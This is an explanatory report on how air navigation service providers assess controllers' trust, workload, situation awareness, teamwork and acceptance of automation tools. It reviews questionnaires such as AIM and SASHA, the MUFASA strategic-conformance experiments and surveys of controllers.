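In 2013, NASA researchers instead adapted a general trust scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury had published in 2000. Its twelve items came from research into which words people associate with trust and distrust. Kelly and colleagues had considered the scale for SHAPE but thought that words such as "deceptive" and "underhanded" might make controllers suspicious when they hadn't been before.

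Mercer, Hunt and Martin explain in *Adapting a Human* (2014) that air traffic management still had no validated measure of trust eleven years after SATI was published. For the first of two studies, in January 2013, they kept seven of the items and added one. The key words were safe, confident, reliable, trustworthy, comfortable, suspicious, wary and harmful. Controllers rated each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

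*The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) describes the study, in which four retired controllers guided simulated arrivals towards Atlanta with tools that predicted each flight's delay and advised speeds. The researchers made the predictions worse by adding errors to the wind forecast and the assumed aircraft performance. They tested six combinations, one without errors, in two runs of 55 minutes each, and gave the questionnaire after every run.

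The controllers' answers to the eight items were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92. This statistic measures how closely answers to different items move together and usually lies between 0 and 1. Positive words scored on average 3.9 points higher than negative ones, so the controllers trusted the automation. Their trust changed little as the errors changed, and the positive ratings stood out in only one combination, which had large wind errors. Controllers changed how they used the advised speeds in that combination and in one other. Hunt concludes from this that trust and reliance are related but distinct.

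That conclusion is plausible, but the study is too small to support it well. Hunt removed the data of one controller who stopped using the speed advice after the second run, which left three. That controller had complained that the tool was "jumping all over the place", so the analysis excluded the person who most clearly distrusted it. The statistics also appear to treat each controller's answer to each item as a separate case, so three people count as fifteen for the five positive words. A high alpha shows that the items are related, but not that they measure trust. Hunt recommends a larger sample in a more current environment, and a factor analysis to test whether the items measure one thing or several. She advises against using active controllers because they would need retraining on the new tools, but notes that younger, active controllers might differ slightly from those she studied.

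Mercer and colleagues report high consistency across this study and a second one in September 2013, which used eight of the original twelve items. They wanted to measure a controller's general attitude to a system, with little effect from temporary problems such as a bad wind forecast, and stable scores fit that aim. However, an insensitive scale would also produce stable scores, and stability is a drawback for a provider that wants to know whether trust matches a tool's reliability. SATI suits that purpose better because controllers rate each tool separately, but the provider also needs reliability figures. NASA's shorter scale may be more useful for following attitudes to a whole system over several months. Neither questionnaire measures whether controllers follow a tool's advice, which requires experiments.

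### How to build the right amount of trust

Kelly's report has 22 principles, drawn from research, simulations and visits to control centres in Rome, Malmö and Stockholm. The main ones lead to these choices:

| Principle | What a provider should do |
|---|---|
| Involve many of the future users, from every group | Give approach and tower controllers a say if the system will reach them. Rome involved 20% of its controllers |
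| Make the tool reliable before anyone assesses it | Fix the software before trials, and say so clearly if controllers are testing a prototype |
| Keep misses rare | Set a conflict detector to catch every conflict that controllers can plainly see, and accept a few per cent of false alarms |
| Do not use training to make up for poor design | Redesign a screen that hides how the tool works |
| Explain when and why the tool makes errors | Brief controllers on its known limits, and test whether they have understood |
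| Practise failures | Include faults and recovery from them in simulator training |
| Show that the tool works with real traffic | Run it in "shadow mode", alongside the operational system, and perhaps use it at night first |
| Allow time, and avoid pressure | Introduce the tool before traffic reaches the limit. Rome spent eight months on training and transition |
| Keep a way back | Retain part of the old system at first, or have extra staff in the room |

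Kelly acknowledges that the principles come more from practical experience than from academic study. The Rome centre never had to return to its old system, which is encouraging, but it is only one centre, and nobody can tell which of its precautions helped.

Some of these principles help controllers judge a tool correctly, but others would increase trust even in a bad tool. Kelly recommends using controllers as trainers, because their colleagues may believe them more readily than they believe developers, and involving users early, so that they feel the system is theirs. If the tool has a serious flaw, both measures could spread unjustified trust through the centre. The trainers themselves should therefore explain the tool's errors. The principle of explaining errors has some experimental support. In studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, described in the literature review, students performed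 better with an automated aid when they knew the conditions in which it was likely to be wrong.

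## Measuring workload, situation awareness and teamwork

A tool that controllers trust completely can still increase their workload, reduce their awareness of the traffic or leave them with less contact with each other. SHAPE produced three other questionnaires to detect these effects.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | When a provider would use it |
|---|---|---|
| AIM (Assessing the Impact of Automation on Mental Workload) | How much effort each mental task takes, and how difficult it is | The tool takes over mental tasks or adds new ones |
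| SASHA (Situational Awareness for SHAPE) | Whether controllers know what the traffic is doing and will do next | The tool filters information, or acts without the controller |
| STQ (SHAPE Teamwork Questionnaire) | How colleagues divide tasks and share information | The tool changes who does what in a sector |

According to SKYbrary, all three suit both simulations and operational trials, and some come in a short and a long version.

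### Why a single workload figure is not enough

If a tool proposes a climb for one of the two converging flights, the controller no longer has to project both paths and compare solutions, but now has to read and check the proposal and watch whether it works. Dekker and Woods had this kind of change in mind when they objected to dividing up tasks. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report from an EU-funded aviation project, warns that designers who do not understand what humans contribute to safety can underestimate it.

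Low (2004), in *A Tool for the Assessment of the Impact of Change*, reviewed research on how automation both reduces and adds to controllers' work. Tools that combine information can relieve a controller's memory, and tools that predict events can make decisions easier. But controllers may also have to monitor more, enter more data, deal with the tool's errors and consider options they did not come up with. If these effects roughly balance, total workload stays about the same even though the job has changed a great deal.

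Workload also depends on which tasks are combined. AIM relies on multiple resource theory, developed by Wickens, who also co-authored the four-function model of automation. In this theory, people have several separate mental resources, and two tasks interfere most when they need the same one. AIM's designers borrowed interference ratings from an older workload model, which rates interference as high between listening and speaking, but medium between listening and using one's hands. Sending a clearance by data link should therefore interfere less with listening to a pilot than speaking it would, even if both take equally long.

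### How AIM works

Specialists from NATS and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas developed AIM for Eurocontrol. They first reviewed existing workload scales, but most could not show which kind of mental task caused the load. One modelling method could, but it needed too much time and training.

AIM has three versions:

- AIM-Q, the long version, lists 46 tasks. Controllers rate, for instance, identifying potential conflicts, choosing a solution, listening for relevant information, and speaking and writing at the same time.
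- AIM-Cog consists of nine separate tests with four to eleven tasks each, so a provider can examine one mental function, such as planning.
- AIM-Hi, the short version, has one item for each of the nine functions.

The nine functions are multitasking, directing attention, processing external information, managing memory, building and maintaining situation awareness, planning, decision-making, solving problems, and team awareness.

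For each item, controllers rate mental effort and difficulty from 1 to 7. They also estimate what percentage of the workload came from the system, from the traffic and from other causes. If there is no comparison run with the old system, they can instead rate the change from their current job on a scale from −3 to +3. Low advises against using AIM if there is no such run and the controllers have no experience of the old system.

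The score for a function is the average rating of its tasks, calculated separately for effort and difficulty. In one of Low's examples, a controller rates the effort of the six planning tasks 6, 6, 6, 5, 7 and 6, which gives a planning score of 6. A score of 6 means more effort than a score of 3, but not twice as much. AIM-Q also yields a score for tasks that make competing demands on the same mental resources. A high score for these tasks suggests the controller has little capacity left for an emergency.

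The functions covered by the 46 tasks overlap, so a single rating, for gathering and interpreting information, counts towards six of the nine scores. Some tasks refer to paper flight strips, which many centres no longer use. No task is specifically about supervising a machine that acts by itself, so a provider testing such a tool should add one and report it separately.

### What happened when controllers tried AIM

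In December 2002, three controllers from France, Belgium and Austria tested AIM in nine simulation runs at Eurocontrol's centre in Brétigny. Two of them worked in each run, each handling a whole sector alone. They considered the East sector harder than the West. They completed AIM-Hi during a pause halfway through each run and AIM-Q at the end.

Traffic was at 120% or 140% of a reference day. At 120%, either 50% or 95% of the aircraft had data link, and the automated tools worked only for those aircraft. The table shows how the overall AIM-Q scores changed when the share rose from 50% to 95%:

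| Sector | Difficulty | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|
| East | Higher | No significant difference |
| West | Lower | Lower |
| Both together | No significant difference | Lower |

The harder East sector became even more difficult with more data link, but a provider that saw only the bottom row would conclude that the increase saved effort. The controllers had never used data link before and found two training runs insufficient. An unfamiliar screen probably adds more effort in a demanding sector, so the East result may not be good evidence about trained users.

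AIM distinguished the two sectors on all four scores where the researchers expected a difference. For traffic levels, Low counts 25 of 36 expected differences as statistically significant, although the detailed results show 24. For data link, 9 of 16 were significant. Low concludes that AIM has "fairly good construct validity", meaning it measures mental workload reasonably well. That seems generous for eighteen sessions by three people, though Low does ask for studies with more controllers, other kinds of automation, other workload questionnaires and a baseline system.

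The researchers also compared AIM with physical signs of workload. Pupil diameter, measured only in the East sector, correlated with 14 of 18 AIM scores, and heart-rate variability correlated with 6. Low accepted some correlations that were significant only at the 10% level. At the usual 5% level, the numbers fall to 12 for pupil diameter and 3 for heart-rate variability.

The scores for decision-making, problem solving, situation awareness and processing external information did not correlate with the pupil or heart measurements. Many new tools are meant to help with these functions, so the evidence for AIM is weakest where a provider would most want it. The ratings may still be accurate, because pupils also react to light, and the heart to speech and movement.

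### Situation awareness

Controllers call situation awareness "having the picture". Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003), in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, describe a widely used model by the researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels. For the converging flights, they would be:

1. Perception: the controller notices both aircraft and their levels.
2. Comprehension: the controller understands that they are converging at the same level.
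3. Projection: the controller expects them to lose separation in eight minutes.

A tool can affect each of these levels differently. A controller who relies on conflict alerts may still see every aircraft on the screen but stop working out where each will be in ten minutes. In a survey reported in *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety* (2021), controllers thought that more automation would make air traffic safer as long as it worked as expected. They also feared losing their skills and situation awareness if their job became monitoring a system and taking over when it failed.

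Jeannot and colleagues reviewed nine existing measures of situation awareness and proposed two new ones. SASHA_Q is a questionnaire about aspects of situation awareness that controllers had identified as important. SASHA_L consists of questions put to controllers during a simulation. For example, someone might ask a controller which of two flights will reach the sector boundary first, and compare the answer with what the simulator shows.

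The questionnaire is easier to use, but controllers can't report what they failed to notice. A controller who never saw a conflict developing may finish the run satisfied with their picture of the traffic. Live queries can reveal such gaps, but they interrupt the work and may draw attention to the aircraft being asked about. They also need someone who knows the traffic well enough to ask relevant questions at the right moment, and Jeannot and colleagues stress the importance of subject matter experts and proper training. A provider could use the queries in a few runs and the questionnaire in all of them.

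Jeannot and colleagues recommended further work to validate both measures. A provider should treat a good SASHA_Q score as a sign of controllers' confidence until it has compared scores with controllers' actual knowledge of the traffic in its own trials.

### Teamwork

A tool can disrupt teamwork without making anyone's tasks harder. The planning controller, at the next desk, can hear the executive controller give a clearance by radio, but has to notice a data link clearance on a screen or be told about it. The controllers may not think of this as extra workload, but the planning controller could agree a boundary level with the next sector that no longer fits the clearance.

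EUROCONTROL based its teamwork measures on a model called SKATE, which covers the skills, knowledge and attitudes that teamwork requires. Besides the questionnaire, the measures include a form for an observer and another on which team members rate themselves. An observer can catch problems that the questionnaire alone would miss. For example, two controllers may both report good communication because each believes they have passed on everything important, while the observer saw three clearances that the planning controller did not know about.

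The 2007 questionnaire should help a provider find out whether the tool has changed how controllers divide tasks and exchange information. Controllers in a sector team might, for example, rate the statements that they knew which tasks were theirs or that their colleague told them in time about a change. These examples are not items from STQ.

Eurocontrol tested its three original measures in a tower simulator at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. Tower teams work differently from the pair in an en-route sector, so a provider should repeat the test with its own teams. The simulation must also use real teams. In the AIM trial, each controller did both jobs in the sector, and the researchers left out the scores for team awareness because there was so little teamwork.

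Automated tools may also come to count as team members. In the 2021 survey, controllers valued adaptability and "mutual performance monitoring", in which colleagues check each other's work. If a tool takes instructions but never alerts the controller to mistakes, the monitoring goes only one way.

### Questionnaires beside other measures

Each way of measuring leaves something out:

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
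|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the run | Which tasks were demanding | Short peaks, and anything the controller has forgotten or never noticed |
| Live workload rating | When workload rose | Why it rose |
| Live queries about the traffic | What the controller knows at that moment | Everything the queries do not cover |
| Task performance, such as missed conflicts or delay | Whether the work was good enough | The extra effort it took to keep it good |
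| Pupil diameter or heart activity | Changes in the body, without interrupting the controller | The cause, which may be light, movement or speech |

Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) is a typical live rating. Every two minutes, a light flashes on the controller's desk, and the controller has thirty seconds to press one of five buttons, from very low to very high workload. Low cites reports that ISA does not significantly affect controllers' work. A missing answer may mean that the controller was too busy to press a button.

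Ratings may also mislead because, according to one account that Low cites, people reporting on their own thinking judge mainly by what they are conscious of and what they have to hold in memory. A tool that relieves memory may therefore improve the ratings more than it reduces the total demand. Measures that do not depend on the controller's opinion help to check for this.

The best combination of measures depends on the tool. Martin and Imbert (2012), in *Introduction of a More Automated Environment in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, presented at a SESAR research conference, assessed how a system that detects and solves conflicts affected controllers' mental workload. For a tool like that, it makes sense to also ask controllers about the traffic, since they may find the work easier partly because they have stopped following it. Providers without in-house specialists can also use SafeTeam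 (2025), which describes how to choose measures of a digital assistant's effect on its users.

### An example with equal traffic

In this invented example, a centre has twelve controllers work a sector at 40 flights an hour, once with the current system and once with a tool that recommends solutions to conflicts. The first nine rows give average AIM effort scores.

| Measure | Current system | With the tool | Change |
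|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking | 4.6 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| Directing attention | 3.8 | 5.3 | +1.5 |
| Processing external information | 3.9 | 4.1 | +0.2 |
| Managing memory | 4.4 | 3.6 | −0.8 |
| Situation awareness | 4.3 | 5.0 | +0.7 |
| Planning | 4.8 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| Decision-making | 5.2 | 3.7 | −1.5 |
| Solving problems | 4.5 | 4.9 | +0.4 |
| Team awareness | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| **Average of the nine** | **4.3** | **4.3** | **0.0** |
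| Live workload rating (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| Correct answers to live queries | 44 of 50 | 37 of 50 | −7 |
| Losses of separation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The separate scores are more useful than the average, which suggests that the tool makes no difference, or the live rating, which suggests that it helps. Controllers put less effort into choosing solutions and more into monitoring. They also had to work harder to form a picture of the traffic, and their answers to the queries suggest that this picture was worse.

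The centre should look at which queries controllers got wrong. If most were about flights for which the tool had proposed the solution, controllers were probably approving clearances without taking them in. The developers could then show the effect of each proposal on the traffic, or let controllers choose between several solutions. If the wrong answers were spread evenly across flights, the screen may be too crowded. Losses of separation are so rare that their absence is little evidence either way.

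The comparison is valid only because both runs had the same number of flights an hour. If the second run had had 35 instead of 40, the lighter traffic could have caused the lower scores. The two runs also need a similar mix of climbing, descending and level aircraft, and half the controllers should start with the tool so that practice does not favour either system.

### Who took part, and under what conditions

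Volunteers may be more interested in technology than their colleagues, and a few of them cannot represent a whole centre. One unusual person can also shift the average of a small group. A provider should therefore report how each controller's scores changed and seek sceptical volunteers too.

Novelty can distort results in either direction. Controllers who are still learning a tool have to think about every input, which makes the workload look too high. Enthusiasm for a new tool can also make them overlook its drawbacks. Controllers have to get used to the questionnaire too. In the AIM trial, AIM-Q took 25 to 30 minutes at first and 15 to 20 minutes by the second half. A provider should allow practice runs with both the tool and the questionnaire.

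Light traffic hides problems because a controller with ten aircraft can check every proposal, correct the tool and still have time to spare. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, avoided this in a simulation by having sixteen controllers work at two traffic levels. The simulation compared paper strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, and a tool for detecting conflicts and trying out solutions. This design lets researchers see whether a tool's effect changes as the sector gets busier.

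SHAPE surveyed controllers across the member states of the European Civil Aviation Conference about age, experience and automation. Low describes its purpose as finding ways to support older controllers in new automated systems. Age is harder to deal with because older controllers have usually also worked longer, and longer with the old equipment, so a difference between age groups could have little to do with age itself. A provider should record age, years of experience and previous use of similar tools separately. If 55-year-olds who have used data link elsewhere do as well as their younger colleagues, the centre needs better training for newcomers to data link rather than a special programme for older staff.

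### Where the saved workload goes

A tool that passes all these tests may still leave controllers as busy as before, because the provider will be tempted to use the time saved to handle more traffic. Low describes the purpose of automation as increasing capacity and optimising workload while keeping the system safe, and the Master Plan relies on each controller handling more flights.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each flight takes 90 seconds of a controller's time and that a new tool reduces this to 72 seconds:

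| Situation | Flights per hour | Time per flight | Share of the hour in use | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 30 | 90 seconds | 75% | 15 minutes |
| With the tool, same traffic | 30 | 72 seconds | 60% | 24 minutes |
| With the tool, more traffic | 37 | 72 seconds | 74% | 15.6 minutes |
| The tool fails, more traffic | 37 | 90 seconds | 92.5% | 4.5 minutes |

The trial would normally compare the first two rows, and its result would be correct. But once the provider raises traffic to 37 flights, controllers are about as busy as they were at the start. If the tool then fails, they have less than a third of the spare time they used to have, even if they can still work by hand as fast as before. Low similarly warns that higher traffic density leaves controllers less time and mental capacity to respond to emergencies.

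A provider that plans to raise capacity should therefore run the trial twice, once at today's traffic to measure the tool's effect and once at the planned traffic to see what the job will be like. The second trial should include a failure of the tool. If controllers cannot cope with the failure at 37 flights, the provider has to accept a smaller increase, for example to 33 flights, which would leave controllers ten and a half minutes of the hour free after a failure.

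## Testing whether controllers will use the tool

Controllers may not use a tool even if it scores well in tests of workload and teamwork. Trust questionnaires do not rule this out, since SATI's developers could not link its scores to controllers' behaviour. A provider therefore has to test separately whether controllers will follow the tool's advice, and decide beforehand what counts as acceptance.

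### What counts as acceptance

Surveys measure stated acceptance, or what controllers say they would be willing to use, often before they have seen the tool. Simulations measure how controllers respond to single pieces of advice, either by recording whether they follow each one or asking how far they agree with it. Only records from the control room can show continued use, meaning whether controllers still rely on the tool months later, when they are free to ignore it.

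These measures can produce different results for the same controller. A controller might say in a survey that a machine should never resolve conflicts, then accept nine out of ten of its solutions in a simulator because they look reasonable and time is short. After a month of live traffic, the same controller might stop using the tool altogether. A provider that had run only the simulation would have expected the controller to keep using it.

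A lack of complaints does not show that controllers accept a tool either. ERASMUS, a project funded by the European Commission, resolved conflicts more than fifteen minutes ahead by changing aircraft speeds so slightly that controllers did not notice. It cut unresolved conflicts by up to 80%, and controllers did not mind being unaware of the changes. In *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst questioned why anyone would study acceptance of such a tool, since controllers cannot object to changes they do not notice.

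### Showing controllers their own solutions

The three researchers belonged to MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation), a project that started in 2011. They wanted to know whether controllers would reject a machine's advice even if the machine solved conflicts exactly as the controllers did. Eurocontrol's CORA project had already tried to build a tool around controllers' own strategies, but it could never guarantee that a solution would match a particular controller's.

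MUFASA avoided this problem by using no algorithm. The researchers recorded how each controller solved a conflict, and later presented the same solution as if a machine had calculated it. They took the idea from a 1987 experiment, which suggested that people find more fault with automation than with their own work, even when the "automation" is a disguised replay of that work. Strategic conformance is their term for the match between the machine's way of solving a problem and the controller's.

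Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes the main experiment, with sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland. It took four weeks:

1. In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts by hand in sixteen two-minute runs. The researchers had built four traffic situations, each with one planned conflict, and made four versions of each by rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points.
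2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recordings into advice. Half the advice for each controller repeated that controller's own solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently, for example by turning the other aircraft.
3. In the last week, the controllers worked the same traffic with the supposed automation. Each piece of advice appeared with a beep, and they had fifteen seconds to accept or reject it. After each run, they rated their agreement with it from 1 to 100.

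Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions. The researchers also compared heavy traffic (8 to 14 aircraft in the sector) with light traffic (3 to 8). The table gives agreement in standard deviations above or below the average rating.

| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
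| Agreement | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

All the differences are statistically significant except the effect of traffic on response time (p = 0.059). Controllers preferred solutions like their own, and were quicker both to accept and to reject them. Overall, they took an average of 4.7 seconds to accept advice and 6.9 seconds to reject it.

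Heavy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as a matching solution did. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate can be a sign that controllers are not checking the advice carefully. The heavy and light runs also used different conflicts, which may explain part of the effect.

The researchers also varied the machine's authority. In one mode, it carried out its solution only if the controller accepted, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In the other, it went ahead after fifteen seconds unless the controller rejected the solution first, which is level 6. They found no difference and merged the two modes. But the modes differed only when a controller let the time run out, which seldom happened. A provider can therefore learn very little from the experiment about how controllers react when authority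 passes to the machine.

The setting was also far from normal work. All aircraft flew at one level, so controllers could not solve a conflict with a climb or descent. Traffic moved at four times its real speed. The controllers averaged two and a half years of experience, three were still trainees, and one worked in a tower. The researchers told them that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Because nobody had to spot dangerous advice, the rejections are evidence only about preferences among safe solutions.

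A smaller problem is that Westin counts 512 pieces of advice, but sixteen controllers with sixteen runs each would have received only 256. Perhaps each controller did one set of runs in each authority mode. The number of times controllers rejected their own solutions also differs, from 64 of 256 in the thesis to 61 on TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2*, but this difference hardly changes the result.

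### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected a quarter of the solutions they had come up with themselves a few weeks earlier. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons for this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), using fourteen Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees.

One possibility was that controllers do not solve the same conflict the same way twice. Each of the fourteen solved the same right-angle conflict four times, in disguised form. Their consistency depended on how the researchers described a solution. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right, but seven consistently sent the aircraft they acted on behind the other one, four consistently sent it in front, and three split evenly between the two. The experienced controllers were all consistent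 in whether they sent it behind or in front, but they disagreed on which was better.

This could explain many of the rejections at Shannon. The researchers there matched solutions by aircraft, type of instruction and direction. A controller who cares mainly about sending an aircraft behind the other, but had once sent it in front, would have been shown that exception as their "own" style.

Another possibility was that controllers were prejudiced against machines. The researchers gave the five experienced controllers advice, attributing it sometimes to a colleague and sometimes to automation. The controllers accepted nineteen of twenty pieces, so the trial could not show a difference in acceptance between the two sources. In a questionnaire, however, they rated the solutions attributed to a colleague as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Two participants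 also reported accepting advice they disagreed with. Controllers in a simulator can therefore accept advice out of politeness or to get through the run.

The researchers also suspected that the display affected acceptance. The nine trainees tried two versions, one of which showed more clearly which aircraft restricted a solution. They understood the reasons for a solution much more easily with that version, but accepted advice equally often with both. Westin and colleagues point out that the clearer version made the traffic easier to understand but didn't show why the machine had chosen one solution over another.

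The trainees accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. Westin and his co-authors count this as a replication of the Shannon result, but that is a generous reading because the difference was only two solutions and was not statistically significant. The evidence that matching advice to the individual helps still comes mainly from the sixteen controllers at Shannon.

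SESAR has since extended this work to artificial intelligence. Its TAPAS project worked on explaining automated decisions. MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation) worked on advice from machine learning, including how closely the advice should match the controller's style and how fully the system should explain it. MAHALO spent two years studying how such systems affect en-route controllers' performance, and *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) offers guidelines for designing them.

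Providers should be careful with personalised advice even if it works. Westin and colleagues propose that a tool first give advice close to the controller's own style, then move gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. They admit that such a tool would sometimes reproduce human errors, and that personal styles could make it harder for one controller to take over traffic from another. Westin's thesis adds an ethical concern, that matching advice to a person can raise trust whether or not the system performs well. A provider could therefore get high acceptance figures for a mediocre tool by personalising it.

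### Is there a tipping point?

Marek Bekier and his colleagues at the University of New South Wales claim that controllers accept more and more automation up to a "tipping point", and resist beyond it. Bekier, in *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, locates this point where the machine takes the decision away from the controller. His thesis consists of three experiments:

- In the first, trust, job satisfaction and other traditional predictors explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept automation. The threshold appeared in the same data.
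- In the second, twenty controllers described what they like and dislike in their tools. Their answers suggested that user-friendliness, functionality and quality matter.
- In the third, people who were not controllers judged various levels of automation. The new factors hardly helped to predict their answers, but the tipping point was at the same level.

The claim that controllers' acceptance drops sharply at a certain level of automation is stronger than the claim that it declines as automation increases. If controllers rated five increasing levels of automation on a scale of 1 to 5, average ratings of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 would show a steady decline with no tipping point. Ratings of 4.5, 4.4, 4.3, 2.2 and 2.0 would show a tipping point between the third and fourth levels.

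Even a sharp drop in acceptance between two levels may not indicate a threshold, because the steps on such scales vary in size and controllers may be responding to a larger step. Averages can also hide thresholds. If each controller refuses everything above a certain level, but that level differs from person to person, average acceptance will fall gradually.

The third experiment is good evidence for where the drop occurs, since people with no job to protect drew the line in the same place. But experience with automation can move that line. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2017), forty people trained on a computer-based air traffic control programme and did two exercises, one with automation and one without. After working with the automation, their tipping point fell, so they accepted less than before. This does not fit the common assumption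 that people only need to get used to a new tool. They may have disliked this particular aid, or understood for the first time what they would be giving up.

The evidence therefore shows where controllers' willingness falls more clearly than how suddenly it falls. The lesson for providers is to ask controllers about the exact change in authority being planned, and ask again after they have tried it.

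### What controllers say they want

The largest of these surveys of working controllers comes from Sweden. Svensson and Rönnberg surveyed 113 controllers in towers, approach units and area control, with an average of 20.9 years of experience, for *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*. The controllers rated statements about future automation from 1 (very much disagree) to 5 (very much agree).

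Controllers agreed most strongly that they should be able to trust the automation and to take control from it whenever they want. They agreed significantly less strongly that they should be able to delegate control to it. They also preferred automation that offers suggestions over automation that makes decisions without them or takes control from them. Less experienced and more experienced controllers did not differ significantly.

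One respondent wanted automation that suggests decisions and carries them out if the controller accepts. This is almost exactly the "director" role at level 2 of the 2025 Master Plan, so the plan's target for 2035 should suit many of these controllers better than its later targets. Others disagreed about whether they wanted to supervise automation. One wrote "Just let me monitor", while another refused to become "a monitor over the system".

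These results are easy to overinterpret. Almost everyone would agree that they should be able to trust a tool, so the top rating is weak evidence of how much trust matters. Svensson and Rönnberg did not specify how much control a controller would delegate, so respondents may have pictured anything from one flight to a whole sector. Many answered "Don't know" when asked what automation they would like. The survey offered only "suggestions" and "decisions", so it cannot locate a tipping point between them.

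Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, asked more open questions in interviews with twenty controllers at one European provider. Radar work, including finding and solving conflicts, made up 38.5% of the controllers' answers about what motivates them, and "challenge" made up another 23.1%. Their most common complaint about the job was having no traffic.

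The controllers' complaints about existing tools were mostly practical. Of 31 negative remarks, 45.1% concerned tools that were awkward to use, 35.5% tools that did not suit their purpose, and 19.4% poor quality, such as false alarms. All twenty controllers denied that automation could do the core of their job better than a human, though Bekier and colleagues concede that the question was leading. The researchers advise providers to automate the boring, standardised tasks first and leave conflicts to controllers.

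### Which tasks controllers would hand over

*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish workshop where researchers tried out that division of work with a digital assistant called DEMA (Digital Enroute Air Traffic Management Assistant). Two controllers tested it in a simulator, and a slightly larger group then discussed it with the researchers. In both prepared scenarios, the controller could delegate a task to the assistant.

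In the first, DEMA coordinated a flight's route close to the sector boundary with the neighbouring sector. The participants considered this workable, although the assistant showed them more detail than they needed. In the second, DEMA offered to manage one flight and resolve its conflicts with three others. The participants saw this as a problem because any of the other pilots could ask for a new route at any time and upset the plan, and they did not know how DEMA would react. They also worried about losing their skills if the assistant handled most situations and returned only the difficult ones.

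The group then designed a third task themselves. A pilot flying from Norway to Poland would like to fly direct, but has to wait, sometimes for thirty minutes, until the direct route is clear of a restricted area. DEMA would keep checking and tell the controller when the route became available. The controller would then take about ten seconds to check the route for conflicts. The participants trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts.

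Lundberg and colleagues suggest that controllers trust or distrust the tools the assistant relies on, rather than the assistant itself. They also offer another explanation, that controllers are more cautious when safety is at stake than when the aim is a shorter route. The workshop cannot establish which explanation is right, because it had so few participants and one of them had never worked as an operational controller.

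The two prepared tasks weaken the idea of a single tipping point. Lundberg and colleagues designed both for level 2 of EASA's scale for AI, where humans delegate tasks to the machine, yet the group welcomed one and objected to the other. The tasks differed in how predictable they were, a factor the National Research Council wanted designers to consider when choosing a level.

### Resistance or sound judgement

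When controllers reject a tool, managers often conclude that they do not want to give up the decision. There is some evidence for this. Controllers enjoy solving conflicts, those in the Swedish survey preferred suggestions to decisions, and they are less willing to use automation at levels where the machine starts to decide. If the managers are right, a better algorithm will not help much.

The other reading is that controllers are right that the tool is poor. The complaints in Bekier's interviews are about awkward and unsuitable software, and the objections to DEMA's conflict resolution are specific and technical. The arrival manager that advised exact speeds failed because controllers often could not follow its advice. On this reading, the provider should fix the tool and stop trying to change controllers' attitudes.

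The readings are not entirely separate. Controllers answer for the clearances in their sector, so it is reasonable for them to want the decision, especially if they cannot predict what the machine will do. A wish to keep authority may therefore be a judgement about responsibility as much as about the tool. But the two readings predict different results if a provider varies the tool's quality and its authority separately:

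| Condition | If controllers mainly resist losing the decision | If controllers mainly judge quality |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice, controller approves | They accept most of it | They accept most of it |
| Good advice, machine acts unless vetoed | They veto much more often, or switch the tool off | They let most of it through |
| Some bad advice, controller approves | They still accept most of it | They reject the bad advice and keep the good |
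| Some bad advice, machine acts unless vetoed | They veto good and bad advice alike | They veto mainly the bad advice |

The second row is the most informative because controllers have no reason to object to the tool except its authority. To make sure they consider the advice good, the provider could use MUFASA's method of replaying solutions that the same controllers have repeatedly chosen.

To avoid MUFASA's problem with the two modes, such a test needs moments when a controller is busy with other aircraft and the time to respond runs out. The provider must also count these cases separately, because silence means rejection in one mode and consent in the other. Attributing some of the advice to a colleague, as in the Swedish follow-up, would show whether controllers object to machines or to any advice, but it would take many more than five controllers.

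A mixed result is likely. If controllers veto more good advice once the tool is allowed to act by itself, but the extra vetoes stop after a few weeks, unfamiliarity was probably the cause. If the extra vetoes continue, the provider could keep the tool at approval level, or give it authority only over tasks controllers are glad to give up.

### A test plan

The following plan is one way for a provider to apply these lessons to a tool that recommends solutions to conflicts. The numbers are only examples.

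Each controller handles the same traffic with the current system, with the tool as an adviser, and with the tool at its planned level of authority. Some of the advice should be the controller's own earlier solutions, disguised. At Shannon, controllers accepted only 75% of these, so a tool could miss a fixed target such as 90% even if it solved conflicts exactly as they do. The experienced Swedish controllers accepted 95% of all advice, so each provider needs to measure with its own staff how often controllers accept their disguised solutions.

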